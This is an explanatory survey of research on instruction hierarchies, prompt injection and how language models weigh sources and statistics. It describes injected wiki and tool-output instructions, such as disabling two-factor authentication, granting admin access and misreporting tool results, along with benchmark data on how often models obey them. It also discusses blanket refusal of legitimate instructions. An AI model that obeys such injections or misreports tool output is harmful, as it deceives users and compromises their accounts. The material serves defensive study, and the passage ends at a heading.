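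In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to carry out the security instructions on a page of a company's internal wiki. An attacker has edited the page to include, among ordinary security advice, instructions to turn off two-factor authentication (the second check at login) and give outside accounts administrator access. Even though the user asked it to follow the page, the assistant should explain why these steps look wrong for a security update and ask for confirmation before changing anything.

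The user wanted the accounts to be more secure and delegated authority to the page based on what they believed it to be. The content of the instructions is evidence that the page is no longer what the user thought it was, so the model is not overruling the user here. To decide whether the instructions have authority, the model has to judge who probably wrote them.

In less dramatic cases, a useful test for the agent is whether the user would be surprised to learn that the file contained the instruction. Nearly all users would be surprised by a request for their passwords, but few would be by a line about indentation in a contribution guide.

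### Why blanket refusal fails

A model that ignored every instruction outside the user's own messages would be safe from the simplest prompt injections, but it would also hand-edit the folder that the README protects, run the tests with the wrong command and break the project's formatting rules. OpenAI also counts this strictness as an error. In the shop example, a reply that refused free shipping but left out the line of thanks would violate the Spec, as would one that granted the discount.

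Ignoring an instruction can also mean losing the information in it. A landlord's order, for example, may contain a deadline. An agent can learn which option to avoid from a test program's hint to overwrite an expected value. Even a prompt injection is worth reporting, since the user may want to know that someone has tampered with the page.

A blanket ban would also prevent someone with authority from making a tool output binding, as with the permission checker described earlier. An agent that treated "access denied" only as background information would be less safe.

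### How often models resist

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *IH-Benchmark*, which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer published in July 2026, measures how well models from many developers follow such a ranking. In 499 of its 2,688 scenarios, a user's request conflicts with a system message, and in 1,824, an instruction in a tool output conflicts with what the user wants. The remaining 365 are controls without a conflict.

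The tool outputs include emails, calendar entries, files and web pages. Some scenarios give the model a finished tool call and its result. In others, the model works as an agent in a simulated coding, retail or health support system, where it chooses its own tool calls and their effects persist. In the coding simulation, the injection is in the repository's README, which the agent has to read to complete its task.

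The researchers tested 32 model configurations and ran every scenario five times on each. A model passes if it follows the higher-ranking requirement. The researchers group these requirements into seven categories and give each category equal weight within its type of conflict, so that a category with many scenarios doesn't dominate the score.

On average, models followed the system message in 84.6% of conflicts with a user, but followed the user in only 69.6% of conflicts with a tool output. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B-A22B to 97.8% for GPT-5.4, and Qwen resisted just 5.4% of the instructions in tool outputs. The two types of conflict use different tasks, so the gap between the averages doesn't isolate the effect of the source. Still, doing well on one type doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. Grok 4.20 followed system messages 92.7% of the time but resisted instructions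 in tool outputs 61.2% of the time.

The averages for all 32 configurations also differ widely by requirement.

| What the higher-ranking instruction protects | Conflict between system and user | Conflict between user and tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Language, wording and format of the answer | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness of reported information | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Confidential information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
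| The user's task and its required steps | not tested | 66.6% |
| Which tool actions the model may take | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| The targets and details of those actions | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | not tested |

Models were worst at resisting tool outputs that tried to change the form of the answer. For example, they resisted an instruction to switch language only 45.9% of the time. They resisted harmful-looking actions much more often, such as 94.0% of the time for instructions to close other customers' support tickets. When users pressed models to break rules set in system messages, the hardest rule to keep was a ban on all tool calls, which models followed in 53.2% of cases.

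The failures over wording can cause harm. Models resisted only 45.4% of instructions to misreport what a tool had returned. An agent that obeys such an instruction takes no forbidden action, but it gives the user a false account they have every reason to believe.

Some failures may also be less clear-cut than the scores imply. Under the Model Spec, users implicitly authorise certain instructions in a README, whereas *IH-Benchmark* treats the instructions embedded in its tool outputs as unauthorised. The paper accepts that other applications may assign authority differently. The benchmark also doesn't detect when a model wrongly ignores authorised instructions, because its control tasks contain no injected instructions. A model that ignored every embedded instruction could still score 100% against tool outputs.

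However, the models usually passed without refusing the user's task. In a sample of 10,000 responses that had resisted instructions in a tool output, an automated judge found that 79.0% fully completed the task and another 16.8% substantially completed it.

### Warnings and wording

Developers can try to protect a model by warning it in the system message. With no warning, average resistance to instructions in tool outputs in *IH-Benchmark* was 63.4%. A short statement that tool outputs are untrusted raised it to 69.3%, and a detailed warning about prompt injection raised it to 76.2%. The benefit depended heavily on the model. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both started at about 31%, but with the detailed warning Grok rose to 88.9% and Nova only to 35.2%.

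The way an injection is written also affects how often models resist it. Average resistance was 75.4% when the instruction simply followed the genuine content. It fell to 69.6% when the researchers added formatting that made the instruction appear to be outside the tool's data, which fits the previous section's evidence that models use such cues to identify a source. It fell to 64.0% when the text also acknowledged the genuine content and asked the model to pause its original task. Grok was again an exception and resisted this last version more often than the plain one.

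Models also resisted more injections when the user described the desired result (71.6%) than when the user named the tool to call (67.7%). The researchers suggest that a clear goal gives the model something to return to after reading the tool output.

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injection in every run, but this doesn't make it immune. The benchmark uses fixed templates, while a real attacker can keep rewriting an injection until it works. False cues about the source misled even the later Claude Opus 5 in Edelman and colleagues' permissive tests. The results also go out of date quickly. HiddenLayer published its scores for GPT-5.4 in July, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

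### More than a handful of levels

A workplace agent may receive instructions from a company policy, a team's settings, several skill files and members of a group chat with different powers. Five or six levels of authority can't express all these differences. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that popular coding agents already use AGENTS.md files in tiers.

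One proposal is to label each instruction with a number for its privilege and start the prompt with a general rule for comparing the numbers. ManyIH-Bench, a test of this approach, has 853 tasks with up to 12 privilege levels. In the coding half, a model solves a short programming problem while following 12 style instructions, some of which contradict each other. For example, an instruction with privilege 7 might require tabs, while one with privilege 3 requires two spaces. Lower numbers take priority, so the model should use two spaces. On average, about six of the 12 instructions apply.

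The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. Zhang and colleagues contrast these scores with GPT-5's system card, OpenAI's published account of its testing, which reports more than 99% on conflicts between two levels.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a model passes a ManyIH-Bench task only if it follows every applicable instruction and, in the coding half, also writes a working program. A model that followed each of six instructions 90% of the time, independently, would follow all six in only about 53% of tasks (0.9⁶). The scores could still be much higher, since Zhang and colleagues estimate from human checks of the benchmark that at least about 80% is attainable.

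A separate experiment provides better evidence that the conflicts themselves are difficult. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of applicable style instructions constant and increased the number of levels from 6, with no conflicts, to 8 and then 12. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 steps they measured across models. The total drop ranged from 6.8 points for a small Qwen model to 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

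With the most reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the coding tasks, up from 15.5% without reasoning, but it still failed nearly four in ten. The format of the numbers also affected results. Switching from a ranking in which 1 is highest to scores in which larger values win lowered the pass rates of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 8 points on the coding tasks. When the researchers changed the scores slightly without altering their order, 16.4% of GPT-5.4's results switched between pass and fail. Some of those switches may be ordinary variation between runs, but the overall pattern suggests that models don't reliably respond only to the order of the numbers.

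These tasks contain no attacks, and the privilege numbers are correct by design. In a real agent, the harness would have to assign them, perhaps from a sender's role or a file's location. Like role labels, the numbers would be only as accurate as the software that assigned them. Zhang and colleagues also write the numbers in ordinary text, unlike role tags, so a stranger could type the highest privilege into a web page. Unless the harness removed or disarmed it, the model would have to recognize the forgery.

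## How a named source changes what a model believes

Labels can affect which claims a model accepts as well as which instructions it follows. Suppose an agent finds two records for Sarah Kim that differ only in her date of birth, with 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. If one record comes from a civil registry and the other from an anonymous social media account, the registry's date is more likely to be correct. Schuster and colleagues measured how much such labels shift a model's answers.

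### Measuring a source preference

The researchers used fictional facts and newspapers because a model may remember real facts or have read opinions about real newspapers, which would have made the results hard to interpret. They took 373 invented people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one attribute at a time, which gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. Both records in a pair are plain tables, so neither has a more persuasive style.

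The sources are also fictional and include government agencies ("Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), newspapers ("Melvidra News Press"), named individuals, and social media users ("@GrantedMortal7505"). The 13 open-weight models, which have 3 to 72 billion parameters, identified the type of source at least 98% of the time.

Each model received two conflicting tables and a question with two possible answers, A and B. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each letter, first without source labels and then with them. They define the source preference as

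SP = P(A with labels) − P(A without labels).

A positive value means the label on A's table helped A more than the other label helped B. The subtraction cancels out any preference for one of the dates that is unrelated to the labels. Many models also favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

In a made-up example, a model sees two unlabelled tables and gives the 1986 date a probability of 60% when the table with that date comes first and 40% when it comes second. When that table carries the registry's name and the other carries a social media user's, the probabilities are 75% and 59%. The labels raise the probabilities by 15 and 19 points, so the model's average preference for the registry is 17 points.

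### Institutions before individuals

Every model preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had named sources, 11 of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above named people and social media users. In the combined ranking, government agencies came first and newspapers second. This order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or replaced the answer letters with numbers.

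All the models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not just responding to big numbers.

A source's personal characteristics had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles. Studies have found that human readers trust men more, so the models did not simply reproduce that bias. The questions were about neutral details such as heights and dates, so the effects might be larger on topics where stereotypes matter more.

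### Stated preferences and actual choices

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. They compared the answers with the models' choices in 195 cases, one for each combination of 13 models and 15 pairs of source types. The stated preference was in the same direction as the model's choices but stronger in 139 cases, and in the opposite direction in 38. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, favoured younger people when it resolved conflicts but rated older people as more credible.

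A larger gap appears in newer models. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models stories in which two observers contradict each other. One observer's earlier reports were right seven times out of eight and the other's four times out of eight. They then swapped the track records and changed nothing else. If track records are a fair guide and the observers' errors are independent, the observer with the better record is right in 87.5% of such disagreements. A model that has to choose should therefore switch sides whenever the records are swapped.

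GPT-6 Sol did so, and its choices changed by 100 percentage points. The change was 73 points for Grok 4.3, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and zero for Qwen3.8-27B. Yet when the researchers asked which observer had the better record, all five models answered correctly at least 98% of the time, so they had the information even though most of them made little use of it.

For some models, a prompt can narrow this gap. Zhang, Jiang and Lu gave two other Qwen models with 27 billion parameters a prompt that restated the evidence, organised it by source, and added a general rule for weighing it. The effect of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 64.4 points in one model and from 4.6 to 65.0 in the other. The rule accounted for most of the increase. The effect hardly changed in a model with 9 billion parameters.

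Schuster and colleagues also let models decline to choose by adding a third option, "Can't be answered". Most models gave it a low probability even when the tables had no source labels and nothing in them could settle the question. The probability ranged from 0.2% for two OLMo models to 59.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. Adding labels changed it little for most models, and 11 of the 13 ranked the sources in the same order as they had without the third option.

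### Ignoring unreliable documents

An agent on the web may find only unreliable sources, or a mix of reliable and unreliable ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined both situations in *The SMeL Test*. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labelled each with a matching web address. In one pair, the encyclopaedia entry gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story recalls reading that it was $9.5 billion.

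The test has three tasks, and in all of them the prompt tells the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. In the first, only an unreliable document contains the answer, so the model should say it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable document contradicts an unreliable one. In the third, the model writes a summary from two documents that contain different facts, and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable one. The table shows the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was from Britannica.

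| Model | Answered from fan fiction alone | Failed to give Britannica's answer | Used the fan-fiction fact in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

o3 nearly always chose Britannica when the documents disagreed, so it could tell them apart. But it almost never rejected the story when it had no alternative, and it used the story's fact in about half of its summaries. A contradiction forces a model to compare two sources, whereas a lone claim does not. Even written reasoning about the source isn't always enough. In one case, Gemini's reasoning noted that fan fiction is not factual, but its summary still included a grant programme that appeared only in the story.

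The documents' style matched their addresses, so these results don't isolate the effect of the address. Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a contradictory detail such as the colour of someone's shirt. The articles in each pair were more alike in style than the synthetic ones, and GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% on the synthetic pairs. Gemini's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%, but nearly all of its errors on the real articles were "I don't know" answers. One of those answers also identified Reuters as the more trustworthy source.

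### Repetition can outweigh the source

In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, repetition was enough to reverse the preference for government agencies over social media users. The researchers compared three ways of adding support for the users' claim:

- When two users each had their own copy of the table, preferences shifted by an average of 33.9 points.
- When both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points.
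- When one user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points.

In the first and third arrangements, every model came to favour the social media claim. The second arrangement had little effect, although it had as many supporters as the first. The third had almost as much effect as the first with only one supporter. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their answer reduced the effect, but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking.

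Newer models vary more. To separate repetition from independent evidence, Zhang, Jiang and Lu first repeated a report, then had a second messenger pass on the same underlying record, and finally gave the second messenger a separate record. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the model's choice of the reported claim.

| Model | Repeated report | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
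|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | +8.3 | +20.0 |

Only the last step adds evidence, so the first two columns should be close to zero. GPT-5.4 came closest, although it had almost ignored the observers' track records. Claude Opus 4.7 gave some weight to mere repetition. GPT-6 Sol believed a claim less after it was repeated, which is also a mistake, since repeating a report doesn't make it less likely to be true.

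### Training a model to discount repetition

Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. The method uses two copies of the model, a "teacher" that stays fixed and a "student" that learns:

1. The researchers write each conflict in two versions, one with each table appearing once and one with a randomly chosen table repeated.
2. The teacher answers the version without repetition, and its probabilities for A and B become the target.
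3. The student answers both versions, and training moves its probabilities towards the target in each case.
4. A final 200 training steps use only the version without repetition, to preserve the original source preferences.

In step 3, training minimises the loss

L = 0.2 · D(T ‖ S₁) + 0.8 · D(T ‖ S₂),

where T is the teacher's target, S₁ and S₂ are the student's probabilities without and with repetition, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Most of the weight is on the second term, which penalises the student for changing its answer when a table is repeated.

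The 1,500 training conflicts involved newspapers and named people, while the tests used government agencies and social media users. The researchers also added a prompt asking the model to consider credibility. When an unattributed table competed with a government one, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The preference for the government source without repetition fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, leaving 72.5% of it. When the competitor was a social media user, the effect of repetition fell 78.3%, and the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

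These figures come from one small model and combine the effects of the training and the prompt. The method may also have a drawback, because after training the model treated two users with separate tables more like two users sharing one table. That is right only if the users copied each other, and the training data had no examples of independent agreement.

### Mastheads and dates

*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) gave models that can read images well-sourced and dubious articles, paired with the name, logo or web address of a real news outlet of high or low credibility, and asked how credible each article was. Instructing the models to weigh only the article's evidence and ignore its publisher cut the outlet's effect by 89% and more than doubled the effect of the article's content. A simple instruction worked much better here than against repetition, although the models and tasks were different.

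Dates can change rankings too. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, asked seven older models to rank 100 passages by relevance to a search query, then to rank them again with invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one. The average date in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of queries. In a separate test with pairs of equally relevant passages, they dated the model's preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025. This reversed up to 25% of preferences on average.

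Those numbers probably overstate the effect of the dates. The top ten started with the oldest possible dates, so any reshuffling would have made it newer, and a second ranking can differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the dates. In the paired test, any change in the model's choice counted as a preference for the newer passage. A fairer comparison would include passages that all had the same date.

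When a situation is changing, a model has reason to prefer the more recent observation, but not the one that appears later in the prompt. Zhang, Jiang and Lu asked models about the state of something at 14:00, and varied when each observation was made and where it appeared in the text. Moving an observation from 08:00 to 12:00 made GPT-6 Sol 99.8 points more likely to accept it, while its place in the text had almost no effect. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of time was 52.3 points, but the model also favoured whichever report came last in the text by 43.7 points.

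### Labels for human and AI authors

In a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) tested the effect of labelling documents as written by a human or by a language model. GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answered 500 questions from each of two datasets. For each question, they received ten documents, only one of which contained the answer, and had to cite the ones they used.

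The cleanest comparison used ten human-written documents and changed only their labels. On one dataset, 57.4% of Llama 3's citations were to the right document when it was labelled "human" and the others "LLM", compared with 45.7% when the labels were reversed. For GPT-4, the figures were 69.1% and 65.8%. Across all the set-ups, labelling the right document "human" improved citation quality measures by 3 to 18 points. It had a smaller and less consistent effect on whether the answers were correct, so the labels mainly changed which documents the models cited.

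This preference for human authors may depend on the wording. In a side experiment by Schuster and colleagues, the sources were "User" and "AI Assistant". Larger models tended to favour the user's table and smaller ones the assistant's, but the Gemma models always favoured the user's.

### Labels for nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, studied opinions rather than facts. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contentious topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author, and the other nine attributed the statement to different authors, such as another model, "a person" or "a person from China".

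When no author was named, average agreement with the statements was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered the ratings that all four models gave. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini.

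DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. DeepSeek was judging whether the opinion suited the speaker, which has no bearing on the quality of the argument. The direction of the bias depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people and slightly less with those attributed to Americans.

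### What search assistants cite

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the web pages that search assistants cite. They put 100 questions on shopping, factual and debatable topics to 12 systems and collected 3,996 sources. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, accuracy and the website's authority. The table shows some of the average scores, with an overall score out of 100. For comparison, the Google row covers the top five ordinary search results.

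| System | Relevance | Accuracy | Authority of the website | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.08 | 81.3 |
| Google search | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.63 | 4.13 | 3.99 | 79.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.69 | 4.08 | 4.18 | 78.5 |

GPT-5's sources were the most authoritative but no more relevant than Google's, which would fit a system that screens pages for reputation. Most of the other systems scored too close together to rank with confidence. On the 45 pages that people also scored, the automatic scores differed from the human scores by about half a point on most qualities and by 0.9 on freshness. One of the researchers also works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

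A citation doesn't show how a model weighed its sources, because the search tool selects which pages the model sees. When Jin and colleagues gave DeepSeek's non-reasoning model two different search tools, its overall source score was 70.1 with one and 76.0 with the other. The choice of questions also matters. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) tested four assistants, including GPT-5, on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation, and Perplexity had the most credible sources.

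### Sound preference or prejudice?

A preference for institutional sources is sound when the institutional label predicts accuracy on the specific question. A civil registry's record of a birth date should count for more than a stranger's claim, because the registry's job is to record births and it has procedures for correcting errors. The registry isn't necessarily a better source on whether its own clerks take bribes. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that special interests can capture institutions and that people on the margins of society can be more credible than the official account.

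A preference becomes prejudice when the label carries no information about the claim, or when the model gives the label more weight than its information justifies. Nationality in the Taiwan example is a clear case. The "written by an LLM" label is less clear, because a reader might reasonably worry about invented facts in AI-written text, but it had no bearing on the task in the Leiden experiment, where the model only had to find the document containing the answer.

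Fictional sources can show which labels affect a model, but not whether it gives them the right weight. Neither of Sarah Kim's birth dates is true, and the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights has no track record, so there is no correct strength for the model's preference between the dates. To measure whether a model's trust is calibrated, researchers need sources with known error rates, like the observers in Zhang, Jiang and Lu's stories.

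Schuster and colleagues also made both claims equally plausible and had the models answer without reasoning first. With real documents, a model may have information about the outlet, the subject and the author's expertise, and one claim is often more plausible than the other. Its answer might then follow a blogger's well-supported claim rather than a ministry's implausible one.

A source's name in an agent's input is often only a claim about where the text came from, so a model that strongly prefers government sources would be easier to fool with a web page headed "Civil Registry". The harness could reduce this risk by recording the address it fetched each page from, or by attaching a measured reliability score to each search result.

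## How the appearance of rigour sways a model

A source's name is evidence about who made a claim. A passage may also contain evidence for the claim itself, such as a sample size, an error margin or a description of the method. A model can check whether that evidence holds together, or it can respond to wording that sounds rigorous. Both habits give the same answer when the evidence is honest, so researchers need passages that sound rigorous but are wrong to tell the habits apart.

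### Relevance before reliability

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied how models answer contested questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They used Google to collect web passages on both sides, then gave a model one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no". A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supported.

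Wan and colleagues then had a language model edit the "yes" passages. Adding scientific references or rewriting a passage in technical language raised its win rate no more than adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, and sometimes lowered it. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Because people treat references and a neutral tone as signs of reliability, they concluded that models rely too much on relevance.

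Adding references to a finished passage doesn't make its claims truer, though, so the models weren't necessarily wrong to ignore them. The five models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat, are also long out of date. *MillStone* (2025), a later study of how evidence sways models' opinions, objects that the prompts may have biased the answers. It also cites a finding by Aggarwal and colleagues that adding statistics and quotations to a text raises its rank in AI search results.

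### Four sources in a workplace thread

Pradhan and Goley sharpened the test by making a source's numbers impossible while leaving its description of its method unchanged. Each trial is a workplace chat in which four sources give conflicting figures and someone asks the AI assistant for its best estimate. In the venture capital version, an investment team wants to know what share of a start-up's customers stay with it. The sources are a senior partner, a bank's research report, an executive at another company and the team's own analyst. The other two versions concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of an infection in a county.

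Only the presentation of the analyst's figure varies, across six levels:

- a bare claim that the analyst's model gives 49%;
- a plausible method, with 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts;
- the same method with a valid 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52%;
- the same method with an impossible interval of 48.97% to 49.03% and a minute p-value;
- a specious method, made of technical terms that don't suit the task;
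- the specious method with a statistic for how well it fits the data.

The interval of 0.03 percentage points either way is impossible with 2,400 accounts. For a rate of 49%, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51/2,400), or about 1 percentage point, so the interval should extend about 2 points either way. The narrower interval would need more than 10 million accounts.

The other two flaws take more knowledge to spot. In the marketing thread, the analyst reports a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the adverts did nothing) of 0.00003 from an experiment across 14 regions. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the real split with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the public health thread, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between sewage samples and clinical data, but measurement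 error limits it to about 0.75.

Pradhan and Goley also varied which sources agreed, who disclosed a conflict of interest and whether the authority spoke as a senior. That made 2,304 conditions per domain, and they sampled each one 20 times from six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

### The Source Preference Index

To measure how far a model follows the analyst, they define the Source Preference Index as

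SPI = (estimate − consensus) / (focal value − consensus),

where the focal value is the analyst's figure and the consensus is the mean of the other sources' figures. An index of 0 means that the model kept to the consensus, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's figure.

In one trial the other three sources gave 85%, 82% and 80%, a consensus of about 82%, and the analyst gave 49% with the impossible interval. Sonnet 4.5 remarked in its reasoning that the interval was "suspicious" and that "something seems off". It then decided to give the analyst significant weight and to estimate "around 52-55%". Taking the midpoint, 53.5%, the index is

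(53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 28.5/33 ≈ 0.86.

The model had moved 86% of the way towards a source that it had just questioned.

A high index can be reasonable, because the analyst is the only source in the thread who describes any data, and a sensible reader might well prefer the analyst's figure to a partner's hunch. But it is a mistake to give the figure extra weight because of statistics that can't be true.

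### What the statistics add

When the other three all opposed the analyst, a plausible method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 over a bare claim. The specious method had very little effect, so models aren't swayed by just any jargon. Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.018 across all conditions, although the disclosures were oblique, such as a remark that a company "came in on the B" (an earlier funding round).

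Adding impossible statistics to the method description raised the index about 74% as much as adding valid ones. If a valid interval would raise the index by 0.10, an impossible one would raise it by about 0.07. An impossible statistic should not raise the index at all, and arguably should lower it, because it suggests that the analyst made a mistake or invented the number.

The domains differ widely around that average. The next table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, where 25% would mean equal weighting. Unlike the index, this share is an average over every pattern of agreement between the sources.

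| Model | Venture capital: method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Public health: method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
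| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |

In venture capital, where the flaw is easiest to see, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval almost exactly as much credit as no interval. In public health, every model gave the impossible correlation (0.97) more credit than the valid one (0.71). A reader who doesn't know the ceiling would take 0.97 as the better result.

Pradhan and Goley also asked the models which source they would rely on most, without requesting a figure, to rule out the possibility that the analyst's precise number had just anchored the estimates. Models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% for a bare claim. Opus was again more discerning in venture capital, where it chose the analyst 52% of the time with the impossible interval and 98% with the valid one.

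The weak effect of the specious method suggests that wording has to suit the speaker and the task to sway a model. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) found something similar with vague spiritual statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. People rated the scientist as more credible, but the models preferred the spiritual leader in 10 of 12 combinations of model and question format. Rewriting the statements in equally empty physics vocabulary shifted the preference back towards the scientist, largely because the spiritual leader's ratings fell.

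### Noticing a flaw and relying on the source anyway

The models often had the knowledge to do better. Pradhan and Goley showed them the analyst's message alone and asked them to review it for statistical issues. All six criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the useful measure is how often they named the actual flaw. For the venture capital interval, they named it at least 95% of the time. For the public health correlation, five models named it 75% to 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 named it only 20% of the time.

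Marketing was the exception for every model, with scores from 0% to 23%. These low scores are partly excusable, because the analyst doesn't say in the message which test produced the p-value, and a different kind of test could give a smaller one.

Within the thread, models seldom questioned the impossible statistics in their written reasoning. (GPT-5.4's reasoning was not available.) The rate ranged from 12.4% for OLMo to 29.4% for Sonnet in venture capital, and never exceeded 6.3% in the other two domains. When models did question the statistics in venture capital, they still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of cases. Pradhan and Goley call this detection without discounting. Qwen, for example, raised a possible error in the interval, continued "assuming it's correct", and adopted the analyst's figure in full.

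These rates are approximate because a language model classified the reasoning, and it agreed only moderately with a human about which passages questioned a source (Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It missed some passages that questioned a source and flagged some that didn't.

AI reviewers of research papers behave similarly. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that they often raised integrity concerns about fabricated papers but still gave them accepting scores. It also found that requiring an integrity check increased both the warnings and the acceptances.

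The comparison between the isolated message and the thread is imperfect because the two tests differ in more than the number of sources. Models were asked for a statistical review of the isolated message, but for an estimate based on the thread. A model might overlook the flaw in the thread because nobody asked it to look for one.

### Asking models to check

Pradhan and Goley therefore added instructions to the thread. Telling models to think critically about all sources made no meaningful difference. Telling them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered Opus's index from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones. The third instruction was a checklist naming the exact kinds of flaw, such as an interval too narrow for its sample. It is unrealistic because its writer must already know what is wrong.

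| Model | Impossible statistics: no instruction | With checklist | Valid statistics: no instruction | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The checklist made Opus and Sonnet much more suspicious of valid statistics, which is a drawback, but Pradhan and Goley go too far when they conclude that it produces "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment". The gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4's trust in the impossible ones nearly halved while its trust in the valid ones hardly changed. OLMo and Qwen had a different problem, because the checklist increased their trust in both kinds.

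### What the probes decode

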